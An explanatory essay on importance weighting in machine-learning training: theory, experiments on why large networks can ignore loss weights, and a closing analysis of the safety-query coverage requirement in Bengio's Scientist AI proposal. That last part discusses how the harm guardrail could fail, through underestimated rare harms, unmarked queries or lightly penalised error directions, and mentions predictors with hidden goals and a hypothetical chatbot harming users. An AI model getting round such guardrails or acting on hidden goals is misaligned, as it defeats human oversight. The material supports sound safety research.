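Where a candidate gives the less likely answer, h has mean ω(x), but its square is always 1 because h is either +1 or −1. If η is 51%, the margin ω(x) is only 0.02, and detecting such a small disadvantage takes many examples. B may then have to be as large as 1/0.02 = 50.

Multiplying the loss by ω(x) makes the mean of the weighted excess loss and the mean of its square both equal to ω(x)². The variance is then no larger than the mean, so B can be 1. The condition is called "balanceable" when some weight function achieves this. In regression, the corresponding weight is the inverse of the noise variance.

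If γ is the smallest margin anywhere, then in the region where the margin exceeds c, the bound on the weighted model's excess error is γ/c times the bound for plain training. With γ = 0.02 and c = 0.5, it is 25 times smaller. Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which plain training has at least a 10% chance of disagreeing with the best classifier on 1.5% or more of the large-margin inputs, while the weighted model's disagreement there can become arbitrarily small with enough data. At least in that case, weighting improves the model's actual predictions as well as the bound.

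These weights depend on how noisy the outcome is, not on how dangerous the situation is. A moment with a true collision risk of 45% would receive a weight of 0.1, while an empty road with a risk of 0.1% would receive 0.998. The theorem supports upweighting safety-critical inputs only if their outcomes are also more predictable than those of other inputs.

For the remaining inputs, the theorem guarantees only what follows from a bound on the overall error, which is in general no better than the bound for plain training. It does not establish whether predictions on those inputs get worse. Mistakes on low-margin inputs matter little when both kinds of error count equally, but missing a collision at 45% risk may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

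The theorem also assumes that the model is correctly specified and that the weights are estimated from separate data. Splitting the training set in half to provide that data doubles the error bound. The theorem is consistent with the proof by Ge and colleagues that unweighted maximum likelihood is close to the best possible for a correct model, because plain least squares isn't maximum likelihood when the noise is Gaussian and its variance differs between inputs. Maximum likelihood then divides each squared error by the noise variance at that input.

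In their regression simulation, Zhang and colleagues fitted neural networks to 20,000 points on a wavy curve, with noise variance about a hundred times as high at one end as at the other. Over ten runs, the weighted fit had lower error in the low-noise region, and its advantage shrank as they included noisier inputs. In their classification simulation, half the points were in a cluster whose labels were flipped 49% of the time, and weighting gave a more accurate boundary. Misspecification probably contributed to that gain, because a model with linear log-odds can't fit a true probability that is about one half in the noisy cluster, near zero in the next and near one beyond it.

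### Capped, flattened and normalised weights

Developers who want to emphasise danger without losing so much precision usually make the weights milder. For the 10,000 moments above, a cap of 10 or a square root has these effects:

| Weight on pedestrian moments | Share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 7.1 (square root of 50) | 6.7% | 7,550 |
| 10 (capped) | 9.2% | 5,970 |
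| 50 | 34% | 854 |

Capping weights and raising them to a power below one both gain precision by replacing the intended distribution with one that has fewer pedestrians. This moves a misspecified model away from the fit the developer wanted. When weights take many values, a cap changes only the largest, while a power below one compresses all of them. Kimura and Hino describe an alternative, the relative weight Q(x) / ((1 − λ)P(x) + λQ(x)), which can't exceed 1/λ but also introduces bias.

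Capping the weights doesn't always help. In the simulation with the 0.75 spread, Cortes and colleagues saw no change until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. They expect caps to be less useful when large weights reflect the true density ratio than when they come from estimation error. They had more success when they sorted the examples into bands by weight and gave each example its band's average weight. The predictor then learned faster than it did with the full weights.

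Normalising divides each weight by the total, which leaves the effective sample size unchanged because the common factor cancels. It keeps every weight below 1, but the weighted loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the target loss, since the total varies from sample to sample. Cortes and colleagues show that the difference is small with high probability when d₂ is finite and there are enough data. Normalising within small batches has a larger effect. In a batch of 100, a single pedestrian moment would receive 34% of the weight, but if there were three, each would receive 20%.

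The best degree of flattening depends on the amount of data. Holstege and colleagues calculate it for two groups with the same slopes but different intercepts, fitted by a model with only one intercept. The full weight minimises bias under the target distribution, while equal weights minimise variance. Suppose errors near pedestrians are 50 times as important as other errors, the intercepts differ by 1, and there are again ten features and a noise variance of 1. Their formula gives a best training weight of about 49 with 100,000 examples, 43 with 10,000 and 19 with 1,000. The last figure is rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation and only ten of the 1,000 examples would involve pedestrians.

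They also tuned the weights of five existing methods on three image and text benchmarks, retraining only the last layer of each network. Tuning produced a statistically significant improvement in the target measure, at the 10% level, in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Gains exceeded 1% in five cases and reached 5.61% in one. On CelebA, a benchmark of face photographs, one method benefited most with about 10% of the data and less with 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small to choose weights reliably. A developer with very few pedestrian moments has the same problem, because some of them have to be held back from training to choose the weight.

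## Why large neural networks can ignore the weights

A large neural network often has enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, which researchers call interpolation. Weights affect the fit mainly by setting how errors on ordinary inputs trade off against errors on safety-critical ones, and such a network doesn't have to make that trade-off. If it trains for long enough, it can end up close to the model that equal weights would have produced.

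### How the effect fades during training

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs followed the weights. By the end, that share had no clear relationship to the weights, whether the images showed cats and dogs or other things.

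Networks trained with different weights also made similar predictions on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks at each of 17 ratios and found that, on average, 82% of these votes agreed on a test image. Networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because voting averages out some of the randomness, but they provide no evidence that the weights made a lasting difference.

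The effect also faded in BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton trained further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. This further training usually lasts three or four epochs, but at the more extreme weight ratios, BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. A developer following normal practice would have stopped while the weights still affected its predictions.

These class weights are outcome weights, which should inflate the predicted odds of even a perfectly flexible model. The fading of their effect is consistent with that result, because each photograph appears in the training set once, with one label. The recorded frequency of "dog" for each photograph is therefore either 0% or 100%, and multiplying the odds by 256 changes neither. The inflation formula applies when a model has to give one prediction to inputs with different outcomes, and a network that can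 fit every photograph separately doesn't have to. Byrd and Lipton tested this by flipping the labels of 5% of the training images. The network could still fit them all, and the weights still had little effect.

L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect in the cat and dog experiments. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, did not. In a deeper design called a residual network, the weights still mattered after 1,000 epochs if the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Without batch normalisation, the effect faded as usual, a difference Byrd and Lipton could not explain.

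In another experiment, removing some of the cat or dog images from the training set made the network favour the larger class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This is a serious problem for developers, who often use weights because dangerous cases are rare.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with the same network design, ratios from 128:1 to 1:128 and three runs per setting. The predictions converged after about 230 epochs. This supports the original result for that task and design, but is weak evidence about other data or much larger networks. Vo also tried weighting cats against dogs, and cars against trucks, in a network that had to tell animals from vehicles. Accuracy was about 50% with or without weights, no better than guessing, so we can't tell from that test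 whether the weights work.

### Why the boundary stops depending on the weights

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives each example a score and predicts "collision" when the score is positive. Let u be the score if a collision followed and minus the score if not, so u is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−u)), which is close to e^(−u) when u is large.

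If the classifier gets every example right, doubling all its parameters doubles every u and lowers every loss. So no finite set of parameters minimizes the loss, and gradient descent keeps making them larger. The position of the boundary depends only on the ratios between the parameters, which can converge even as the parameters grow.

The examples nearest the boundary increasingly determine those proportions. Suppose two examples have u = 1 and u = 2. The first has about 2.5 times the loss of the second, so a weight of 50 on the second makes its weighted loss much larger than the first's. If the parameters grow tenfold, u becomes 10 and 20, and the ratio of the losses becomes about 22,000. A weight of 50 now makes little difference. Training moves the boundary away from the nearest examples until the margin, its distance to the closest training examples, is as large as possible.

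Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the weights can't affect this limit. Giving an example a weight of 50 is equivalent to including it 50 times. The copies are all in the same place, so the widest-margin boundary doesn't move.

A case with two training examples shows how the boundary gets there. Let x measure how dangerous a moment looks, with a moment that did not lead to a collision at −1 and one that did at 3. The classifier's score is ax + b, so its boundary is at −b/a. If the collision has weight w, the loss is approximately

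w e^(−(3a + b)) + e^(−(a − b)).

At any slope a, the best intercept is b = (ln w)/2 − a, which puts the boundary at

1 − (ln w) / (2a).

| Slope a | Boundary at w = 1/50 | Boundary at w = 1 | Boundary at w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 1 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.96 |

At a slope of 1, a weight of 50 pushes the boundary almost onto the harmless moment, so the classifier raises an alarm for nearly everything between the two examples. As the slope grows, the boundary approaches the midpoint, 1, for every weight w. Gradient descent adjusts the slope and intercept together, so it follows a somewhat different path, but it reaches the same limit by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues.

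The boundary approaches its limit very slowly. At a slope of 10 and a weight of 50, the loss is already about 0.00000003, but the boundary is still 0.2 from its limit. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, while for almost all datasets the distance from the widest-margin solution shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. The share of images classified as dogs is a coarse measure, and it could level off while the boundary is still moving.

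Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extend the result to weighted training. They prove that after t steps the distance from the widest-margin solution is at most of the order

(ln n + D + M) / (γ ln t),

where n is the number of examples, γ is the widest margin and M limits how extreme the weights can be. D measures how far the weights differ from an ideal set concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights can therefore change the speed of training but not its destination. Upweighting safety-critical inputs should help most when they are also the hard cases near the boundary.

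If a linear classifier can't separate all the examples, the weights keep some of their effect. Xu and colleagues divide such data into a part the classifier can separate and a part it can't. On the second part, the best parameters are finite and depend on the weights, as they do for the misspecified models described earlier.

The theory is less complete for neural networks. Xu and colleagues prove that a class of networks without bias terms still converges to the widest margin, but they assume that training nearly minimises a loss with a vanishingly small penalty. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that nobody has rigorously shown that gradient descent finds the widest margin, even in two-layer linear networks. Soudry and colleagues warn that switching to another optimiser, such as the widely used Adam, changes the solution that training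 favours. Byrd and Lipton nevertheless saw the effect of the weights fade with Adam too.

Long training can remove the inflation caused by outcome weights, but it can also make the predicted probabilities overconfident. With the boundary at 1 and a slope of 1, the logistic model gives a moment at 1.5 a collision probability of 62%. Once longer training has raised the slope to 10, the model gives the same moment a probability of 99.3%, although the training data are still the same two examples.

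### Squared error and weights that change

Squared error leads to a similar result for a different reason. An overparameterised linear model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, so it can fit every example exactly in many ways. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, as Soudry and colleagues note. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights change only the multiples. The parameters are therefore always a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the examples.

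The earlier model had to predict a single constant for ordinary inputs with a true value of 0 and safety-critical inputs with a true value of 1. Suppose there is now one example of each, and the model adds a shared parameter to a separate parameter for each kind. If all parameters start at zero, training brings the shared parameter to 1/3 and the separate parameters to −1/3 for ordinary inputs and 2/3 for safety-critical ones. The predictions are then exactly 0 and 1, whatever positive weights the two examples have.

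The weights do change the path that training takes. If the safety-critical example has a very large weight, the model first fits almost only that example, with the shared parameter and the example's separate parameter both near 1/2. At this stage it predicts 1/2 for the ordinary example, whose true value is 0. Further training gradually corrects this error and lowers the shared parameter to 1/3. A developer who stopped early would have a model that was good on the safety-critical input and poor on the ordinary one, but continued training would produce the same model as equal weights.

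The same reasoning covers example weights that change during training, as long as every example keeps enough weight for the model to fit it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof for this case that covers models that are nonlinear in their parameters. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is training on the plain average loss. Once the example weights have settled near their final values, the training error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, so the model's parameters move only a limited distance in total. Adjusting the weights during training is therefore not enough to keep their effect from fading.

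Xu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a second model to choose the weights. At first the weights favoured examples close to the boundary, then they drifted towards the same constant for every example.

### Weights can still change what a network learns first

Zhao and Thrampoulidis show why the early effect can be large even when the final effect is zero. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without example weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and to separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it distinguished the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Test accuracy on the rare digits also rose much earlier.

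They explain the delay with a simplified model trained on squared error, in which each example has its own freely adjustable features. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the features that distinguish the common classes have a signal √R times as strong. The model learns each feature in a time inversely proportional to the strength of its signal. The gap between the first and last features, relative to the time needed for the first, is

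√R − 1.

With R = 100, the last feature takes ten times as long to learn as the first. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis weight each class by the inverse square root of its frequency, the last feature takes about 1.3 times as long, and never more than about 1.41 times, however large R is. Weighted and unweighted training end with the same fit because the model can match every label. The proof assumes equal class sizes within each group and covers only training data, so it doesn't show how well the model will generalise on the rare classes.

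### When a network memorises the dangerous cases

A network can classify every upweighted training example correctly and still fail on new inputs of the same kind. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied this by training models of different sizes on data with a misleading cue. In CelebA, for example, the task was to recognise blond hair, which was strongly associated with women in the training photographs. The researchers weighted the groups so that each contributed equally to the loss, then measured the worst-group error.

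The smallest CelebA network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the networks became wider, training error fell to zero but worst-group test error rose above 60%. A simpler model showed the same pattern on the Waterbirds photographs. The lowest worst-group error there was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit all the training data, while the models that fitted all of it had errors of at least 42.4%. Average test error fell with model size on both datasets, so the problem would not have been visible from the average alone.

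Sagawa and colleagues argue that large networks can ignore the weights because they can memorise examples. A small model can't memorise the heavily weighted minority examples, so it has to learn a pattern that also works for them. But a large model can rely on a misleading cue that works for the majority and memorise the exceptions. Once it has fitted the exceptions, weighting them more heavily doesn't help. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, large models stopped doing worse than small ones on the worst-performing group when the researchers removed the misleading cue or made the groups equally common.

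Models trained without weights had poor worst-group error at every size, so the weights do not appear to have caused the high error in the large networks, but mainly failed to fix it. A collision predictor could fail in the same way by learning that empty pavements are safe and memorising the few recorded exceptions. It would have very low training loss but miss exceptions that were not in its training data.

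Removing examples worked better than reweighting them. When Sagawa and colleagues subsampled the majority groups to balance the data, a large model trained on less than 5% of the examples performed about as well as a small, weighted model trained on all of them. Unlike weighting, removing examples changes where the training points are, so the final boundary can move. It also leaves fewer exceptions for the model to memorise if it relies on the misleading cue. But the discarded examples may be the only ones covering some ordinary situations.

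### Losses that preserve the effect

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is the shape of the loss. An exponential loss falls so quickly that any fixed weight eventually becomes negligible. They replace its tail with one that falls like 1/u^α, where α is a positive constant. In the two-example case, with α = 1 and the best intercept at each slope, the boundary divides the interval so that

(distance to the collision) / (distance to the harmless moment) = √w.

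With w = 9, the distances are 3 and 1, so the boundary is at 0 instead of 1. It stays there no matter how steep the slope gets, because making u ten times larger divides both losses by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also prove that this can improve predictions. In their setting, two classes form separate clusters in a space with far more dimensions than examples, and one class is τ times as common as the other in training but not in testing. The widest-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. With the new loss and a weight close to τ³ on the rare class, the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The usual importance weight would be τ, so a developer who switches to the new loss may need a much larger weight, such as about 1,000 instead of 10 for a class ten times rarer.

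In their experiments on unbalanced image data, neural networks trained with the new loss had up to 9% higher test accuracy than those trained with weighted cross-entropy, the usual exponential-tailed loss for classification. The new loss also gave accuracy similar to or better than that of other leading methods for data whose makeup changes between training and testing.

Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail but change the scores inside the loss. Adding a constant to a score is nearly the same as weighting the example, because w e^(−u) equals e^(−(u − ln w)). The constant ln w becomes negligible as u grows. But if the collision's score is multiplied by one third, that score must be three times as large to give the same loss. In the two-example case, the boundary then tends to 0,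 which is three times as far from the collision as from the harmless moment.

Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear models, multiplicative adjustments widen the margin around the rare class. Their vector-scaling loss combines additive and multiplicative adjustments, and they report that it outperforms existing methods on benchmark datasets. These methods restore the developer's influence over the final model, but they can also restore the side effects of upweighting, because a wider margin around collisions leaves a narrower margin around harmless moments.

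### Resampling instead of reweighting

Drawing dangerous examples more often (resampling) has the same average effect as giving them more weight. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) find that resampling usually works better with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random sample. They explain the difference by analysing the stability and randomness of the steps, and report the same pattern in regression, classification and off-policy prediction, which estimates how well one policy would do from data collected under another.

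The collision predictor illustrates the difference between weighting and resampling. Suppose pedestrian moments make up 1% of the data and have a weight of 50, and training processes one example at a time. With weights rescaled to average 1, one step in 100 uses a pedestrian example, and that step is 33.6 times the normal size. With resampling, about one step in three uses a pedestrian example, and each step is of normal size. The average contribution of pedestrian examples to a step is the same under both methods, but its variance is about 50 times as large with weighting.

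Large steps can also overshoot. If a normal step removes 10% of the error on an example, a step 33.6 times as large would shift the prediction by 336% of that error, leaving it wrong in the opposite direction by more than twice the original error. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce this problem but do not remove the underlying difference in noise.

Resampling does not stop the effect of the weights from fading. It repeats examples without moving them, so the widest-margin boundary stays the same. Its advantage is more reliable training. Subsampling, which leaves examples out, can change the final boundary because it may remove some of the points that determined it.

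### When the weights still matter

Weights are most likely to matter when training stops long before the model fits all its training data. This is common when developers fine-tune a network for a few epochs, as with BERT. Pretraining a language model may also involve only a few passes over the data, so the effect of weighting its sources has less time to fade. But Kimura and Hino cautioned in 2024 that researchers did not yet understand how importance weighting behaves in large language models, and the small image experiments can't show this.

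When training stops also affects how much the weights matter. Soudry and colleagues show that classification can keep improving after the training error reaches zero, even while validation loss rises. A developer who stops when validation loss starts to rise may therefore keep more of the weights' effect than one who waits for accuracy to level off. Neither rule is designed to control how much errors near pedestrians count.

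A regularisation penalty has a similar effect because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Suppose the loss in the two-example case includes a penalty of λa² and the collision has a weight of 50. The boundary settles at 0.07 with λ = 0.1, at 0.52 with λ = 0.001, and at about 0.62 with λ = 0.0001, so the effect of the same weight depends heavily on the penalty. Byrd and Lipton object to this dependence because the penalty normally serves a different purpose and there is no obvious way to choose it so that the weights have their intended effect. Xu and colleagues add that a stronger penalty may not improve predictions on new data, because it also changes the margins.

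When outcomes are noisy, weighting them has a lasting effect only if the model can't memorise them. Suppose the training set contains 100 almost identical moments in which a cyclist comes out from behind a lorry, and two of them end in a collision. A large network might use irrelevant details to fit all 100 outcomes, and the effect of the weights would then fade. A model that can't tell the moments apart has to give them all the same collision probability, which is 2% without weights and about 51% if collisions have a weight of 50.

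Training only part of a network can also limit its ability to memorise. In last-layer retraining, the developer refits only the final layer of a trained network. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies loss weighting in this setting when the final layer has too few parameters to fit every example. The loss weights can then still affect the result, even though the full network is large.

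When the effect of the weights fades during training, their benefits and side effects both disappear. A weighted collision predictor that ends up with the same function as an unweighted one is no better near pedestrians and no worse on empty roads, and any blind spot it has would have been there without the weights. In practice, training usually stops between the early stage, when the weights matter a lot, and the limit, where they may not matter at all. Developers therefore need to compare the two models at the point where they intend to stop training, because a comparison after much longer training could miss both the improvement near pedestrians and the damage elsewhere.

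## Safety-query coverage in the Scientist AI argument

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an AI system whose central component, the Predictor, only estimates how likely statements are to be true. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a formal safety argument for it in June 2026 and revised it in July. One requirement of the argument is that questions bearing on harm get at least a minimum share of the weight in training, which is a form of upweighting. The size of that share matters because real training stops short of its ideal target, and the main theorem is meant to hold at every step along the way. If training reached the target, the size would make no difference.

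### The Predictor and its guardrail

A query consists of a statement y and some context x, and the Predictor Q returns a probability, Q(y | x). *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating it would mean starting with prior probabilities for all possible explanations of the world, updating them on a fixed dataset, and using the results to compute the probability of y given x.

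The Predictor answers dangerous questions the same way it answers any others, so the software around it includes a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives a probability of 55%. Before releasing this answer, the software uses the Predictor again to estimate the probability of serious harm with and without releasing it. If releasing the answer would add too much risk, the software withholds it.

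Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.1% if the software withholds an answer and 1% if it releases the answer. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer. If the Predictor wrongly puts the second probability at 0.15%, an error of less than one percentage point, the rise is only 0.4 and the guardrail lets the answer through.

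Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. The Predictor may forecast these effects, but training may not favour it for causing them.

### What the requirement asks for

The training objective is an average of per-query losses:

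J(Q) = average of J_(x,y)(Q) over queries drawn from π.

The distribution π sets how much each query counts. Under Requirement 5.17 (5.15 in another version of the paper), safety-relevant queries must make up at least a share τ of π, where the designer chooses τ > 0. These queries include the guardrail's questions about harm and every other query whose released answer could change the probability of the designated harm. The toxin question is therefore safety-relevant, as are the questions about the consequences of answering it.

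This is input weighting, since π depends on the query and not on the correct answer, so the posterior remains the best answer for any τ. Outcome weighting would move the best answer away from the posterior, but Bengio and colleagues require the posterior to be the only minimiser of J.

### What a larger share buys

Let A be the average loss on safety queries and B the average loss on all other queries, with a loss of zero meaning exact agreement with the posterior. If safety queries hold a share of exactly τ, the total loss is

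τA + (1 − τ)B.

Neither term can be negative. If the total is at most e, it follows that

A ≤ e / τ and B ≤ e / (1 − τ).

Bengio and colleagues don't give this derivation, but it follows from their definition of the objective.

To relate these limits to the guardrail, suppose the loss on each query is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, which is the extra log loss from a wrong probability. Estimating a 1% probability of harm as 0.15% then gives a loss of about 0.0105. The last column below shows the largest share of safety queries, by weight, that could have this error while the total loss stays within 0.001.

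| Share τ | Limit on safety queries | Limit on other queries | Safety queries that could have the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.00105 | All |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 19% |
| 95% | 0.00105 | 0.02 | 10% |

If safety queries have a 5% share, a total loss of 0.001 is compatible with a guardrail that fails in this way on every safety query. Raising the share to 50% cuts the loss limit on safety queries to a tenth and less than doubles the limit on other queries. Going from 50% to 95% roughly halves the limit on safety queries but multiplies the limit on other queries by ten. The requirement sets only a minimum share, so it would also allow 99%, which puts the limit on other queries at 0.1.

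These limits aren't forecasts, because A and B can't both reach their limits at once, and a Predictor with spare capacity might improve on safety queries without getting worse at anything else. The comparison also assumes that training reaches the same total loss under both sets of weights, which may be difficult. For example, a Predictor with an average loss of 0.01 on safety queries and 0.0005 elsewhere has a total loss of 0.000975 at τ = 5% but 0.00525 at τ = 50%. The tighter limit applies only if further training brings that total down to 0.001.

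Lower accuracy on the other queries can also affect safety. The design includes an Explainer, a second model that proposes statements relevant to a query. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are, and the system can average over them to improve its answer. An estimate of the harm from a toxin recipe might therefore depend on ordinary estimates about chemistry or the availability of ingredients. If upweighting makes these less accurate, the harm estimate can become less accurate too.

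A developer also couldn't measure e directly, because J compares the Predictor with a posterior that takes too much computation to calculate. Training uses only a sample of the possible queries, and Bengio and colleagues leave corrections for finite data and computation to future work. The limits are therefore more useful for comparing values of τ than for certifying a particular Predictor.

### Errors that the average can hide

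Safety queries can have a low average loss even if a few of them have very wrong answers. Suppose τ is 50%, and one thousandth of the safety weight is on queries where the true posterior probability of harm is 1% but the Predictor gives one in a million. Each of these answers raises the loss on its query by about 0.08, but together they add only 0.00004 to the total loss. Bengio and colleagues respond to worries about approximation by saying that errors will appear as elevated loss or uncertainty. In this case, a developer could easily miss the increase in loss, and the Predictor's answers would show almost no uncertainty.

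Log loss makes the problem worse because it penalizes underestimates of rare harm only lightly. Lowering the log-odds by the same amount as in the earlier example, but from a posterior of 50%, would give an estimate of 13% and raise the expected log loss by about 0.40. That is 38 times the increase from lowering 1% to 0.15%, although both errors distort the guardrail's calculation equally because it works in log-odds. Multiplying the weight of every safety query by the same factor doesn't change this ratio. Bengio and colleagues don't prescribe a particular loss, so a designer might find one that does better.

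Some errors may produce no training signal. Bengio's earlier essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* identifies "missing modes" as the really serious danger. These are plausible explanations of the data to which the network gives almost no probability. If one of them predicts a catastrophe, the network can be confidently wrong about harm, and sampling explanations from the network won't reveal the mistake because the missing one almost never comes up. An exact calculation of J would include this error, but a practical estimate based on the network's own samples might not, in which case no weight can correct it. Bengio proposes sampling from a more exploratory model and making sure the network considers the theories humans have already written down.

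The requirement also assumes that someone can identify the safety queries. Some are easy to recognise, because the guardrail always asks whether releasing a given answer would cause the designated harm, and a developer could generate that question for any answer. But nearly all of these questions would be about harmless answers, so even a 50% share might include very few about dangerous ones. Other safety queries look ordinary. The answer to a question about delivery times could supply the last detail of an attack, and if nobody marks the question, increasing τ reduces its influence. Using the Predictor to find such queries would be circular, because a Predictor that underestimates the harm would also fail to mark the query. Later sections cover experiments on failures in groups that nobody marked.

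The queries in deployment may also differ from those in training. Bengio and colleagues assume in their accuracy argument that, with enough training, the Predictor comes close to the posterior on almost all queries it will receive in deployment. The coverage requirement, however, applies to π, which may differ from the distribution of deployment queries. If some queries are up to M times as common in deployment as in training, the average loss in deployment can be as high as M × e, where e is the average training loss. For example, a topic with one part in 100,000 of the training weight could make up 1% of the queries in one application. M is then at least 1,000, so with a training loss of 0.001, the upper bound on average deployment loss would be at least 1.

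The guardrail's use of the Predictor is a reason for a large τ. According to LawZero, the guardrail estimates harm twice for each user query, once with the answer released and once without, so at least two thirds of the Predictor's calls are about harm. If safety queries held only 5% of the training weight, their share of calls in use would be about 13 times their share in training. Raising the training share to 50% would reduce this ratio to 1.3. This mismatch is a reason for importance weighting even if errors about harm are no worse than other errors.

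### Loss bands and directions the loss barely penalises

The main safety theorem doesn't bound the average loss on safety queries. Bengio and colleagues instead sort all possible Predictors into narrow loss bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same total loss. They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the designated harm above a chosen limit, as judged by the exact posterior. The theorem states that, at any point in training,

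probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases this fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The inequality follows from the definitions by simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether both factors are small. Coverage supports the claim about R_shell by making errors on safety queries count towards the total loss, so a Predictor with many such errors has to be more accurate elsewhere to stay in the same band. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argued that predictors with goals of their own occupy an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors.

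Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 crucial messages each, which requires the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all of them. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and mistakes in learned predictors often share a cause. If ten independent misunderstandings were behind all 10,000 mistakes, the fraction would be one in 10^20. If a single blind spot about how emotional dependence develops were enough, the fraction would be 1%, and the mistakes would not require a hidden goal.

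Remark B.4 in the paper's appendix describes a related weakness. The harmful deviations from the posterior may lie in directions that the loss barely penalises, and a loss band contains many Predictors that deviate in such directions. Suppose a Predictor can deviate in a million independent directions, of which 100 matter for the harm, and the loss is a weighted sum of squared deviations. If all directions have equal weight, a typical Predictor in the band has 0.01% of its squared deviation in the harmful directions, and the paper's idealised formula gives a probability below e^−18,000 that a random Predictor has at least 1% of it there. But if the loss penalises the 100 harmful directions 10,000 times less than the rest, a typical Predictor has about half of its squared deviation in them.

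Estimates of very unlikely harms may well be directions of this kind. Log loss penalises a small error in log-odds about 250,000 times less when the posterior is one in a million than when it is 50%.

If each of the million directions in the example corresponds to one query, upweighting the 100 neglected queries by a factor of 10,000 makes the penalties equal again. This works only for queries that the developer has identified. Any other harmful direction remains lightly penalised, and its penalty gets even smaller when the developer rescales the weights to sum to one.

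### Does weighting by harm create a preference over outcomes?

A developer who gives harm questions more weight is making a value judgement, but at an exact fit this doesn't make the Predictor less disinterested, because the posterior is the same for every τ. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, compares the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. Improving such a model's hurricane forecasts wouldn't make it favour or oppose hurricanes.

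This is less clear when the fit is imperfect, because a developer could, deliberately or by accident, choose weights that leave the Predictor accurate about one possible future and inaccurate about another. Bengio and colleagues respond by requiring π to be invariant under consequence-shuffling. A shuffle rearranges possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, suppose a fair coin toss will decide whether the eastern or the western factory gets a faulty valve. If the factories are otherwise symmetrical, swapping heads and tails turns a question about an explosion in the east into one about an explosion in the west, so the two questions must have the same weight.

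The invariance condition prevents the weights from favouring one future over another that the prior treats alike, but it may also limit upweighting. If the same coin toss instead decided between an explosion and a pay rise, the question about the pay rise would need as much weight as the one about the explosion. If a shuffle turns every safety query into a different query outside the safety set, both sets must have the same share of π, so neither can hold more than 50%. If 19 shuffles produced 19 such sets with no overlap, the safety queries could hold at most 5%. This limit isn't in the paper, but it follows from the condition. It may rarely apply, because many shuffles are so complicated that the resulting queries would exceed the maximum length, and the condition doesn't cover those cases. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens, so it is unclear how much the condition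 restricts the weights.

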